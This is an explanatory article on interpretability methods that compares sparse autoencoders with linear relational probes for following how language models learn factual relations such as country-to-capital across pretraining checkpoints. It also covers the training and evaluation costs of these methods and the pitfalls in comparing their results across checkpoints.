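# Sparse autoencoders compared with relational probes: training cost, labelling, and whether features recur across checkpoints and model sizes

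## What are sparse autoencoders and relational probes?

Sparse autoencoders and relational probes are two methods for studying what a language model represents internally. Suppose a researcher wants to follow how a model comes to represent the relation between a country and its capital. Developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. An early checkpoint may complete "The capital of France is" with the wrong word and a late one with "Paris", so the model acquired a link between countries and their capitals somewhere in between. The researcher has to look for that link in each checkpoint and compare the results.

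In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith, Wiegreffe and Elazar (2025) used a relational probe to study 25 factual relations in eight checkpoints from OLMo, a family of open models with public training data. They considered using a sparse autoencoder, the more popular method, but decided against it.

### Hidden states, directions and superposition

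A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector for every token, called the hidden state, which is typically several hundred to several thousand numbers long. Each layer adds to the hidden state, first with information from other tokens and then with the result of a transformation at the token's own position. The hidden state is therefore a running sum of what earlier layers have added, which researchers call the residual stream.

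The obvious way to read a hidden state is one number, or "neuron", at a time. This mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several things that have nothing to do with each other. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this is a country" or "this text is a question") than it has neurons, so features have to share them. On this view a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and a hidden state $x$ is approximately a weighted sum of the directions for whichever features are present:

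$$x \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the feature is present.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that $d$ numbers can keep many more than $d$ features apart, provided few features are present at once. If at most $k$ out of $m$ features occur in any one text, then on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to store all $m$ and to read each one off, approximately, with a weighted sum. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The construction uses directions that are almost perpendicular, so each feature that is present disturbs the reading of any other by less than $\epsilon/k$, and $k$ of them together disturb it by less than $\epsilon$.

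The same paper distinguishes a feature's writing vector, along which the model writes the feature into the hidden state, from its reading vector, which should be used to measure it. The two can point in different directions, but the reading vector for "France" needs to be nearly perpendicular to the writing vectors of the other features.

None of this shows that real models work this way throughout. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat superposition as a hypothesis. They point out that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own, and that some representations are not linear. They regard linear directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

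### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover the directions from the hidden states alone, with no list of features to look for. It has two halves. The encoder turns a hidden state $x$ of length $d$ into a longer vector $z$ of length $m$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

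ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent. Each latent has a column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its decoder direction, which is multiplied by the latent's activation and added to the reconstruction. Together, the columns are called the dictionary.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

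The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term pushes most activations to zero, and is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks.

A made-up example shows how the terms pull against each other. Let the hidden state for the token "France" be (4.1, 2.9, 1.0, 1.2), and let the dictionary have eight latents, five of them inactive here. The other three are:

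| Decoder direction | Activation | Contribution | Label a person might attach later |
|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 4 | (2, 2, 2, 2) | name of a country |
| (½, ½, −½, −½) | 2 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | France |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | text about geography |

The contributions add up to (4, 3, 1, 1), with a squared error of 0.06. All three latents contribute to the first neuron, so its value of 4.1 would mean little on its own.

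If the other latents include one for each of the remaining single neurons, the autoencoder can rebuild the hidden state exactly, using four latents with activations 4.1, 2.9, 1.0 and 1.2. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the exact version has a loss of 0.92 and the three-latent version has a loss of 0.76, so training favours the sparser one. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the losses are 0.092 and 0.13, so training favours the perfect reconstruction, from which a person learns nothing new. The loss has no term for whether people can interpret a latent, so researchers rely on sparsity to produce interpretable latents as a by-product.

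The sum of activations is a proxy for the number of active latents, which is what researchers care about. They can't train on the count directly because a small change in an activation almost never changes the count, so it provides no training signal. An autoencoder could lower the penalty by making every activation tiny and every decoder direction enormous, so researchers usually fix the directions at length one. The penalty also reduces genuine activations, an effect known as shrinkage. If a latent's best value would be $a$ without the penalty, the optimum with it is $a - \lambda/2$.

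A researcher runs the language model over a large corpus, collects the hidden states at one layer, and trains the autoencoder on them. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights of the encoder and decoder. The resulting autoencoder is trained for one layer of one checkpoint.

Most of the later designs change how the autoencoder limits its active latents:

- The original design uses ReLU with the penalty above, often called an L1 penalty.
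- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models at OpenAI, keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token, sets the rest to zero, and needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so a token that carries little information can use one latent while another uses more than 80.
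- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and trains on the count of active latents by way of an approximate gradient.
- Matryoshka SAEs, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, organise the dictionary instead: the first few latents must rebuild the hidden state by themselves, then a larger group that includes them must do so, and so on up to the full set.

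The nesting in the last design keeps specific latents from crowding out general ones. In an ordinary large dictionary, separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks can replace a latent for punctuation in general, because training for sparsity favours activating one specific latent over activating both a general and a specific one. A small group that must reconstruct the input by itself has too few latents to give each punctuation mark its own, so the dictionary's first latents are general ones.

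Better reconstruction of hidden states at a given sparsity does not reliably bring better results on downstream tests, as Barez and colleagues note. The papers that introduced these designs often rank them by reconstruction, but I would not read much into such a ranking for the country-to-capital task.

 Such a ranking is therefore weak guidance for the country-to-capital task.

The mathematics of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) comes from 1990s work on sparse coding, which broke natural images into a few basic components each. In 2023, two studies, one led by Trenton Bricken and the other by Hoagy Cunningham, applied the idea to small language models and found latents that were easier to interpret than neurons. In 2024, Anthropic trained a dictionary with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million ever became active. The same year, Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4,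 using 40 billion tokens, and reduced the share of dead latents to 7%. By October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) had surveyed 138 studies. Large SAEs already existed when Merullo and his co-authors published in 2025, so a reader could fairly have asked why they had not used one.

### Starting from a named relation

With an SAE, the researcher trains first and then finds out what the latents respond to, usually by looking at the texts that activate each one most. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to find this out. With a relational probe, the researcher starts by naming the relation and collecting pairs that belong to it, such as France and Paris or Japan and Tokyo.

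Next, the researcher gives the model a prompt with a few completed examples, followed by a new subject, and records two hidden states: $s$, the state for the subject ("France"), and $o$, the state from which the model produces the object ("Paris"). The researcher then tests whether one simple function maps $s$ to $o$ for every country. In the probe called a linear relational embedding (LRE), that function is an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. Merullo and his co-authors, who adopted the LRE from Hernandez and colleagues, estimated each map from eight examples.

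The two methods also return different kinds of object. An SAE latent is a single direction with a strength, and it can mark that a token names a country, or that it names France. A relation such as "country to capital" maps many inputs to many outputs. An SAE trained on one layer describes the hidden states at that layer and leaves out the computation that turns one state into another. Even a very good SAE might therefore have latents for France, Paris and capital cities but nothing for the relation itself, which the researcher would have to piece together.

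A failed probe is also easier to interpret than a feature missing from a dictionary. If an affine map fits badly at an early checkpoint, either the relation did not have this simple form there or eight examples were too few to find it. If no latent for capitals turns up in a dictionary, the model may still represent the feature, and there are more possible causes. Lamsiyah and colleagues list four: the choice of representation, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data and the encoding procedure.

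A probe can detect only the relations a researcher chooses to test, so someone who tests 25 relations won't discover an unexpected twenty-sixth. Barez and colleagues similarly say that supervised methods are more direct when the concepts are known in advance, while SAEs suit open-ended discovery.

### The three reservations

Merullo and his co-authors made a short case against SAEs, but not in the published paper. The paper explains only why they chose LREs, which let them "predefine the concepts we want to search for" and cover thousands of terms with a handful of examples per relation.

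The reservations come from the file of a conference poster that Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) titled *Linear structure of relations forms in LMs’ hidden representations*. The file contains leftover draft text, including a related-work section with a reminder to make it more concise and fill in the missing parts. One sentence there explains why the authors did not use SAEs:

- Finding interpretable latents "is not always straightforward".
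- Training has costs.
- It is "not clear whether we could extract the same features across checkpoints/models".

These are working notes. They cite no experiment for any of the three concerns, mention cost only as "training costs", and hedge the other two. The concerns are still sensible for this study, which examined eight stages of training in two sizes of OLMo. Training an SAE for each checkpoint would have taken sixteen runs for every layer of interest. Someone would then have had to search sixteen dictionaries, each with perhaps tens of thousands of unlabelled latents, for the ones related to capitals.

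The third reservation combines two different comparisons, one across checkpoints and one across model sizes. Checkpoints of one model have hidden states with the same number of dimensions, so a researcher can at least measure the angle between a decoder direction from an early checkpoint and one from a late checkpoint. Models of different sizes usually have hidden states with different numbers of dimensions, in which case the angle is undefined.

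The word "features" can refer to what a model represents or to the latents an autoencoder learns. A model may represent capitals in the same way at two checkpoints while separately trained autoencoders divide up the hidden states differently. If a latent disappears between checkpoints, the model may have changed, or only the autoencoder's set of latents (its dictionary) may have changed. Comparing the two dictionaries is not enough to tell which. A crosscoder learns one shared set of latents for several checkpoints to try to rule out a change in the dictionary.

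## How does a relational probe follow one named relation through training?

A relational probe tests the same relation at every checkpoint. The researcher fits a map from subjects to objects at one checkpoint, scores it on other subjects, and repeats this at the next checkpoint. Because the method uses no dictionaries, a change in the score has fewer possible causes than the disappearance of a latent, but it can still have several causes other than the model learning the relation.

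### From one prompt to an affine map

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, adapted the LRE, an idea from around 2000, to modern language models. Their running example is the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which a model completes with "trumpet". Here $s$ is the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" in some middle layer, and $o$ is the last-layer hidden state at the end of the prompt. Everything the model computes between the two is a function $F$, which also depends on the rest of the prompt, $c$:

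$$o = F(s, c)$$

$F$ passes through many non-linear layers, but any smooth function is close to a straight line over a short enough distance. The first-order Taylor expansion gives that line. Around one particular subject state $s_0$, it is

$$F(s, c) \approx F(s_0, c) + W(s - s_0)$$

where $W$ is the Jacobian of $F$ at $s_0$, a matrix of slopes. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number in $o$ changes as the $j$-th number in $s$ changes. Collecting the terms that don't involve $s$ turns this into an affine map:

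$$F(s, c) \approx Ws + b, \qquad b = F(s_0, c) - W s_0$$

If $s_0$ is the state for Miles Davis, the map automatically gives the right output for him, so the useful test is whether it also gives "guitar" for Cat Stevens and "tuba" for Carol Jantsch. It can do this only if $F$ has roughly the same slope for all musicians.

One subject gives a noisy estimate of that slope, so Hernandez and his co-authors averaged over eight. With $J_i$ for the Jacobian at the $i$-th example,

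$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left[F(s_i, c_i) - J_i s_i\right]$$

For each example, the prompt first gives the other seven as completed sentences, so that the model is likely to output an instrument rather than some other plausible word. The average is an unbiased estimate if the non-linear part of $F$ and the slope of that part both average to zero across subjects.

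The procedure involves no training, and $W$ consists of the model's own derivatives. A trained classifier, by contrast, can learn a relation from labelled examples even if the language model does not use that relation.

Two settings need tuning before the map works well. The first is the layer that $s$ comes from. For the relation between athletes and their sports in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the map works from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then fails abruptly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that later layers drop information about the subject to make room for information about the next word. When they removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport came straight after the athlete's name, the map no longer failed at later layers.

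The other setting is a scale factor $\beta$. Between two countries, the output of GPT-J for the capital-city relation changes about 4.2 times as much as $W$ predicts, and between two athletes about 2.5 times as much. The model rescales its hidden states to a standard size at several points, so the Jacobian can get the direction of a change right and its size wrong. The final form of the probe therefore multiplies the slope:

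$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

For GPT-J the authors settled on $\beta = 2.25$ for every relation.

### Faithfulness and causality

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model have the same top next token. The LRE has to match the model's answer even if that answer is false. If a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", a faithful LRE also produces "Sydney".

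A map can be faithful while depending little on the subject. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes $s$ from the formula, leaving a constant that gives the same answer for every subject. In GPT-J, that answer matched the model's 17% of the time, averaged over relations, compared with 43% at $\beta = 1$ and 59% at $\beta = 2.25$.

Causality tests the map by running it backwards. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the researcher takes the output state $o'$ that the model computes for Cat Stevens and solves for the change in the subject that would produce it:

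$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

The researcher then adds $\Delta s$ to the hidden state for Miles Davis and lets the model finish its computation. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top prediction, and causality is the share of edits that succeed. After such an edit, GPT-J continued the sentence with "guitar live with his band".

The exact inverse of $W$ makes poor edits because it amplifies noise along the directions that $W$ shrinks most. Suppose $W$ multiplies one direction by 2 and another by 0.01, and the desired change in the output is 4 along the first and 0.1 along the second, where the 0.1 is mostly noise. The inverse divides each change by its multiplier, giving 2 and 10, so the noise dominates the edit. Hernandez and his co-authors instead keep only the directions that $W$ stretches most. The number of directions they keep, called the rank, is the third setting to tune. The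 edit loses real information if the rank is too low, and the noise returns if it is too high.

They applied both scores to 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts. Of these relations, 26 are factual, 8 involve common sense, 6 are linguistic and 7 capture biases, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. The LRE reproduced the model's answer for most subjects in 48% of the relations. It beat every simpler alternative they tried, including a linear regression trained on eight examples and a version that only added a constant vector to $s$, without a matrix. Causality was usually higher than faithfulness and averaged 81% in GPT-J.

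GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched those answers more than 6% of the time. The linear methods tended to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The authors guess that such large sets of possible answers need a more complicated procedure spread over several layers.

### Twenty-five relations across pretraining

Merullo and colleagues used this probe to study why some relations become linear and others don't. They took 25 relations, with 10,488 distinct subjects and objects, from the same dataset. They later dropped the relation between landmarks and continents because the answer was Antarctica 74% of the time. They tested OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B at eight checkpoints each (after 41, 104, 209, 419, 628 and 838 billion tokens, then 1 and 2 trillion), as well as the fully trained GPT-J.

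The original method used only examples that the model answered correctly, which was a problem for early checkpoints. An early checkpoint might not have eight correct answers for a relation, and the correct ones would differ between checkpoints, so a change in the score could come from a change in the examples. Merullo and his co-authors dropped this requirement. They compared maps fitted on eight correct examples, on half correct and half incorrect examples, and on eight incorrect examples, and found no considerable difference in either score. This is plausibly because the Jacobian measures how the output responds to the subject, and that response can have the right form before the right answer becomes the model's top prediction. The comparison covers only relations for which OLMo-7B made enough mistakes to supply the incorrect examples.

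This let them use the same eight examples for every checkpoint and model. Each checkpoint has its own map, with its own $W$ and $b$. They chose a scale for each relation instead of one per model, and they chose the layer by causality.

They preferred causality to faithfulness for comparing checkpoints because an early checkpoint may produce the same token for almost every subject. A map that always produces that token would score almost perfectly on faithfulness, and its score would fall as the model improved. It would not score well on causality, because a constant map can't supply an edit that changes the model's answer.

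For the other half of the study, the researchers wrote a tool to count how often a subject and its object, such as "France" and "Paris", had appeared in the same training sequence up to each OLMo checkpoint. The tool searched about 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's training batches in about a day on 900 processors. The researchers had no access to GPT-J's batches, so for that model they counted co-occurrences within whole documents instead. On OLMo, the counts from the two methods correlated at 0.99.

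Subject-object co-occurrence correlated with causality at 0.82, more strongly than the frequency of subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59) alone. The paper also reports the average co-occurrence count above which causality averaged more than 0.9, which it treats as nearly perfect linearity. This threshold was about 1,100 for GPT-J, 2,000 for OLMo-7B and 4,400 for OLMo-1B. The paper's abstract swaps the figures for GPT-J and OLMo-7B, so the order of those two is unreliable. Either way, OLMo-1B, the smallest model, needed at least twice as many co-occurrences as the larger ones.

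More surprisingly, the stage of training hardly mattered. Relations that had passed the threshold by 41 billion tokens already had good LREs, and relations that passed it later acquired them later. If this is right, the curve for country to capital mostly follows how much text about countries and capitals the model has been trained on. But the threshold is an average over a whole relation, so it gives little information about when the model learned any one capital.

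The evidence is correlational. Showing that co-occurrence causes linearity would require pretraining models on altered data, which the authors could not afford. The correlation was also weaker (0.42) for eight commonsense relations, where co-occurrence is a poor measure of how often a text states the fact. For example, a text can explain what a historian is without using the phrase "researching history".

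A later study suggests that the strength of the link depends on how it is measured. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, fitted LREs for 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, a newer model in the same family. Co-occurrence correlated with faithfulness at only 0.46, less than object frequency alone did (0.57). They used faithfulness where the earlier study used causality, correlated ranks instead of raw values, and counted documents instead of training sequences, so the lower correlation isn't a failed replication. Still, 0.82 should not be taken as a general constant.

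Merullo and his co-authors also used LRE scores to predict how often a term had appeared in the training data. A regression fitted on OLMo-7B and applied to GPT-J put 65% of objects within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when it used only the model's output probabilities. LRE scores are rates between 0 and 1, so a researcher can compare them between models whose hidden states have nothing in common. Individual predictions could be far off. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. For subject-object pairs, the method barely beat simple baselines in most tests.

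The regression includes a separate "hard" causality score, which counts only edits that make the new answer the top prediction. This was the original definition of causality, so the ordinary score in this study was presumably more lenient, and its 0.9 may not match a 0.9 in the 2023 paper.

### When the model answers correctly and the probe fails

For most relations, causality rose together with accuracy, the share of correct answers the model gave after five completed examples. In the final OLMo-7B, the two differed by 11 percentage points or less on average. Causality was sometimes higher than accuracy. At one stage, the relation between foods and their countries of origin had a causality of 65% and an accuracy of 42%.

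By contrast, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, but causality reached only 44%. The stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average, far below the threshold. The relation between products and the companies that make them showed a similar gap. Someone who used causality to date when the model learned the constellations would wrongly conclude that it never learned them.

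The gap could mean that the model computes the answer non-linearly, or that the information isn't in the hidden state where the probe looks for it. The names of the stars make the second explanation quite likely. Rohweder and his co-authors examined what OLMo-3-7B associates with each subject before any relation comes up. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the top associations were "machining", "CNC" and "manufacturing", because the model connected the abbreviation with computer-controlled machine tools. A prompt with several completed examples indicates that "Cnc" is part of a star's name, and the model may then work out the constellation from the abbreviation later in the computation. An LRE that starts from the subject's state would miss this later step.

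In other cases, a low LRE score may be due to the Taylor expansion. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) replaced the expansion with a trained linear layer. Their probe uses the hidden state of a text alone to predict the probabilities the model assigns to a few possible answers when it is also given a question about the text. When the question was whether a sentence is in the past, present or future tense, the probe's error was about 0.02 on Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.23 on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, measured as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities (zero means identical). They report finding linear structure that LREs missed, so a low LRE score doesn't rule out a linear map.

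Each of their tasks has a handful of possible answers, far fewer than the hundreds of chief executives a probe might have to choose among. The trained layer also lacks one of the LRE's advantages, because it could learn part of the task from its training examples.

Results also varied with the wording of the question. Hernandez and colleagues found that four ways of asking for a capital gave almost the same faithfulness, from 84% to 87%, but Valer and colleagues found mixed effects when they changed both the instructions and the permitted answers (from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False", for example). A study across checkpoints should therefore keep both the prompt and the examples fixed.

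### High scores with little behind them

Linear probes can also score well on a model that has not learned anything. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on the hidden states of Pythia-6.9B, from a family of open models with published checkpoints. In one task, the classifier had to tell whether the recipient was the first or the second name in prompts like "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", where the answer is Jane. It was right 92.8% of the time on the untrained model, whose weights were still random.

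An untrained network has learned nothing about gifts or recipients, but its random layers still mix the input tokens into the hidden state, and a probe trained on labels can find a pattern there. A score of 0.95 at a later checkpoint would therefore be very weak evidence that the network learned the relation during training. Researchers can correct for this by also running the probe on the untrained model and reporting the gain over that baseline.

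LREs are less exposed to this problem because they have no classifier to train, but they do have a version of it. Valer and colleagues point out that if a model gives the same probabilities for every input, a linear map can reproduce them trivially. To detect this, they propose a score that compares the entropy of the average probabilities with the average entropy across inputs. It reaches 1 when every input gets the same probabilities. The earliest checkpoint in the OLMo study had already been trained on 41 billion tokens, so the study has no untrained baseline for either of its scores.

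Both LRE scores can also be spurious because they are based only on the first token of the answer. When Rohweder and colleagues fitted LREs for the years in which US presidents were born and elected, faithfulness was a perfect 1.00. The tokenizer had made the space before each year a separate token, so the LRE only had to match the model in predicting a space. Moving the space into the prompt lowered the scores to 0.74 and 0.79. For the relation between people and their universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always produces "University" would score well without distinguishing Oxford from Chicago.

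These errors can change during training. If an early checkpoint answers "University" for everyone and a later one starts its answers with the actual names, the first-token score can fall even as the model learns more. Rohweder and his co-authors recommend scoring complete answers, which would avoid this problem, but they did not test a method for doing so.

Probe results from early in training also call for caution because a model's hidden states can contain information before its readout can express it. The readout, or unembedding, is the matrix that turns the final hidden state into a next token, and it has to be learned too. He et al. found that after 512 training steps, a classifier could tell almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's hidden states whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, while the model itself was still at chance when choosing between "is" and "are".

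Faithfulness and causality are both measured through the readout, so a low score at a very early checkpoint might reflect the readout rather than the relation. In the Pythia models, the readout reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. The first OLMo checkpoint that Merullo and his co-authors tested comes about 2% of the way through, so most of this effect may have passed by then. Anyone who adds earlier checkpoints to find the start of a curve will have to account for this effect.

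### The same question with a different mechanism

Even if none of these problems applies, a rise in the country-to-capital score from 0.3 to 0.9 may not mean that the model has developed a mechanism for capitals. The retest on OLMo-3-7B gives some reason to doubt that the score is specific to that relation.

Rohweder and colleagues tried to predict faithfulness without using the relation. They put each subject into the prompt "{} is known for", applied an average Jacobian taken from other entities of the same type, and recorded how high the model's answer to the real question ranked in the result. A high rank for a country's capital, for example, suggested that the model already represented the capital before the prompt asked for it. Across 28 relations, this score correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

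They then swapped parts between LREs. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the LRE for capitals named 12 capitals correctly. When the authors kept its constant term $b$ but used the matrix from the LRE for largest cities, it also named 12. With a matrix estimated from a prompt about currencies it named 6, and with the constant alone it named none. The reverse swap, which combined the constant for largest cities with the matrix for capitals, named 8 largest cities instead of 12. The constant seems to carry most of the information about which relation is meant, and the matrix seems mainly to bring out what the model associates with the country. However, the sample is small, and the authors chose the scale factor after looking at some of the same countries.

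On this evidence, a rising score for capitals could partly come from the model representing countries in more detail generally. A sensible control would follow a second relation with the same subjects, such as country to currency. If both scores rise together, the change is probably in how the model represents countries. If only one rises, the change is more likely specific to that relation.

A theoretical result supports this. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) proved that a one-layer model can memorise $R$ facts about each of $N$ subjects, one for each relation, if each subject's vector is a stack of $R$ blocks with one answer in each. The vector needs only $6R\log N + 1$ dimensions, and the rest of the model only has to pass on the block that matches the relation in the prompt. When they trained such models on random facts, the learned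 vectors had approximately this structure. They could also freeze the part that selects the block, supply vectors for a new set of facts, and get correct answers.

In the proof, either a small feed-forward network or a set of attention heads (the components that move information between tokens), one for each relation, can select the block. For a fixed relation, both selections are linear, so an LRE should fit either equally well. A model could in principle switch from one to the other during training with no effect on faithfulness. A constant faithfulness score therefore doesn't imply a constant mechanism, though large pretrained models may not be built like these toy ones.

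Refitting the probe hides some changes too. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list of entities with a task for each, followed by distracting text and a question about one entity's task. They trained a probe to classify the answer from the hidden state, then tracked its accuracy while the model went through reinforcement learning on coding problems. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 with the probe frozen, but only to 0.792 when they refit it at each checkpoint. About half of the frozen probe's drop in accuracy therefore came from the probe no longer matching the hidden states.

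The OLMo study fitted new LREs at every checkpoint, so none of them was out of date. But this also means that two checkpoints can both score 0.9 with quite different maps. Applying the earlier checkpoint's $W$ and $b$ to the later one's hidden states would show how much the map had changed, and would take almost no compute once both maps exist.

Models may respond differently to edits at different stages of training, which complicates comparing causality scores across checkpoints. Ravulapalli and Chadha also tried to correct a model's mistakes by pushing its hidden state towards the right answer. In Pythia-1.4B this fixed 9 of 324 mistakes after 1,000 training steps, 239 of 298 after 8,000 steps and 241 of 271 at the end. Random pushes of the same size fixed 5, 12 and 21 at the same checkpoints. The exact numbers are provisional, because the edited layer varied between checkpoints and some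 of the files behind the paper are not public. But if such edits have almost no effect on a model early in training, its causality score will be low however it represents the relation.

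## What does it cost to train sparse autoencoders for many checkpoints?

The draft text behind the OLMo study lists "training costs" as a reason against SAEs but gives no figure. Training an SAE on one layer of one 7-billion-parameter checkpoint takes a modest amount of compute, perhaps a day and a half on a single GPU. The total becomes large when a researcher trains SAEs for every layer, several settings or dozens of checkpoints.

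Besides training the SAE, the researcher has to run the language model to produce hidden states, store them if more than one SAE will use them, repeat the training at other widths and sparsity levels, and evaluate the results.

### Measured training and evaluation times

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four SAEs with 32,768 latents each on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with over 2 billion parameters. Each run used 1.5 billion tokens and took about 12 hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. Twelve more SAEs each used 300 million tokens and took about three hours. Another 35, with 4,096 latents, took 20 to 30 minutes each, mainly because they trained on synthetic data, which didn't require running a language model.

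Chanin spent 500 to 650 H100-hours evaluating the SAEs, compared with 84 training them. The evaluation covered 244 snapshots of the SAEs saved partway through their own training, all from the same language model, and ran six kinds of evaluation on them. That is two to three H100-hours per snapshot, so a study that evaluates one finished SAE per checkpoint would still spend most of its GPU time on training. Chanin estimates that the whole project, including exploratory runs, used two to three times the listed compute, or 1,400 to 2,600 H100-hours.

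Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained many small SAEs instead of a few larger ones. For each of three models they trained 30 SAEs, covering five designs and six sparsity levels, with about 16,000 latents and 500 million tokens each. They used two Nvidia A800 GPUs, which are older than the H100:

| Model | Training all 30 SAEs | Six benchmarks, per SAE | Steering test, per SAE |
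|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 17 hours | 54 minutes | 15 hours |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 37 hours | 72 minutes | 16 hours |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60 hours | 138 minutes | 23 hours |

Training took a surprisingly short 34 minutes per SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Running the language model separately for each of the 30 SAEs would probably have taken more than 34 minutes per SAE, so many of them likely trained on the same hidden states.

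The steering test adds a latent's decoder direction to the hidden state while the model generates text, and a second language model then judges the text. Testing 100 latents per SAE with ten instructions and six strengths requires thousands of generated texts. For the 30 Gemma-2-2B SAEs, the test takes about 450 hours, more than 25 times as long as training them.

A study of checkpoints can skip most of this benchmarking, because it only has to establish whether the SAEs reconstruct their hidden states about equally well and which latents respond to capitals. Two of the six benchmarks are not worth running, because they take 20 to 40 minutes each and Chanin found that they can give an SAE lower scores the longer it trains. The most reliable of the six, a set of 113 classification tasks, takes only 5 to 15 minutes once the language model's hidden states are saved.

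### Tokens, width and repeated runs

The cost of training an SAE varies because researchers disagree widely about how long to train one. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 50 million tokens. For the same layer, Google DeepMind trained SAEs with about a million latents on 16 billion tokens, 320 times as many.

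Wider SAEs need more training tokens and more computation per token. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of latents. The computation per token grows in proportion to $n$, so total training compute grows as about $n^{1.6}$, and doubling the width roughly triples it. OpenAI did not have enough compute to train its 16-million-latent SAE to convergence.

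Training can waste some of that computation on "dead" latents, which never activate. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. They added a loss term that trains dead latents to predict what the active ones fail to reconstruct, which increases computation by about 10%.

A short SAE training run is riskier when comparing checkpoints than when studying one model. Chanin cautions that SAEs trained on 300 million tokens may not have converged. If training stops too early for the SAEs of two checkpoints, their dictionaries may differ because of where it stopped.

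Researchers also rarely get the settings right the first time. For their ReLU baseline on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues tried four learning rates and five sparsity penalties, and each run made eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. TopK SAEs don't require a search over sparsity penalties.

In a checkpoint study, it is sensible to search for good settings at one checkpoint and reuse them for the others. This may require rescaling the hidden states, whose size can vary by orders of magnitude within one model. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) divided the hidden states at each layer by a constant so that their average squared length was one, which let the same settings work more reliably across layers. Rescaling should also help across checkpoints, though they tested only finished models.

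### The largest releases

Gemma Scope, built by Lieberum and his co-authors at Google DeepMind, covers every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. It has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 if versions with different sparsity are counted separately, and most were trained on 4 or 8 billion tokens. The project used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, or roughly $6 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations.

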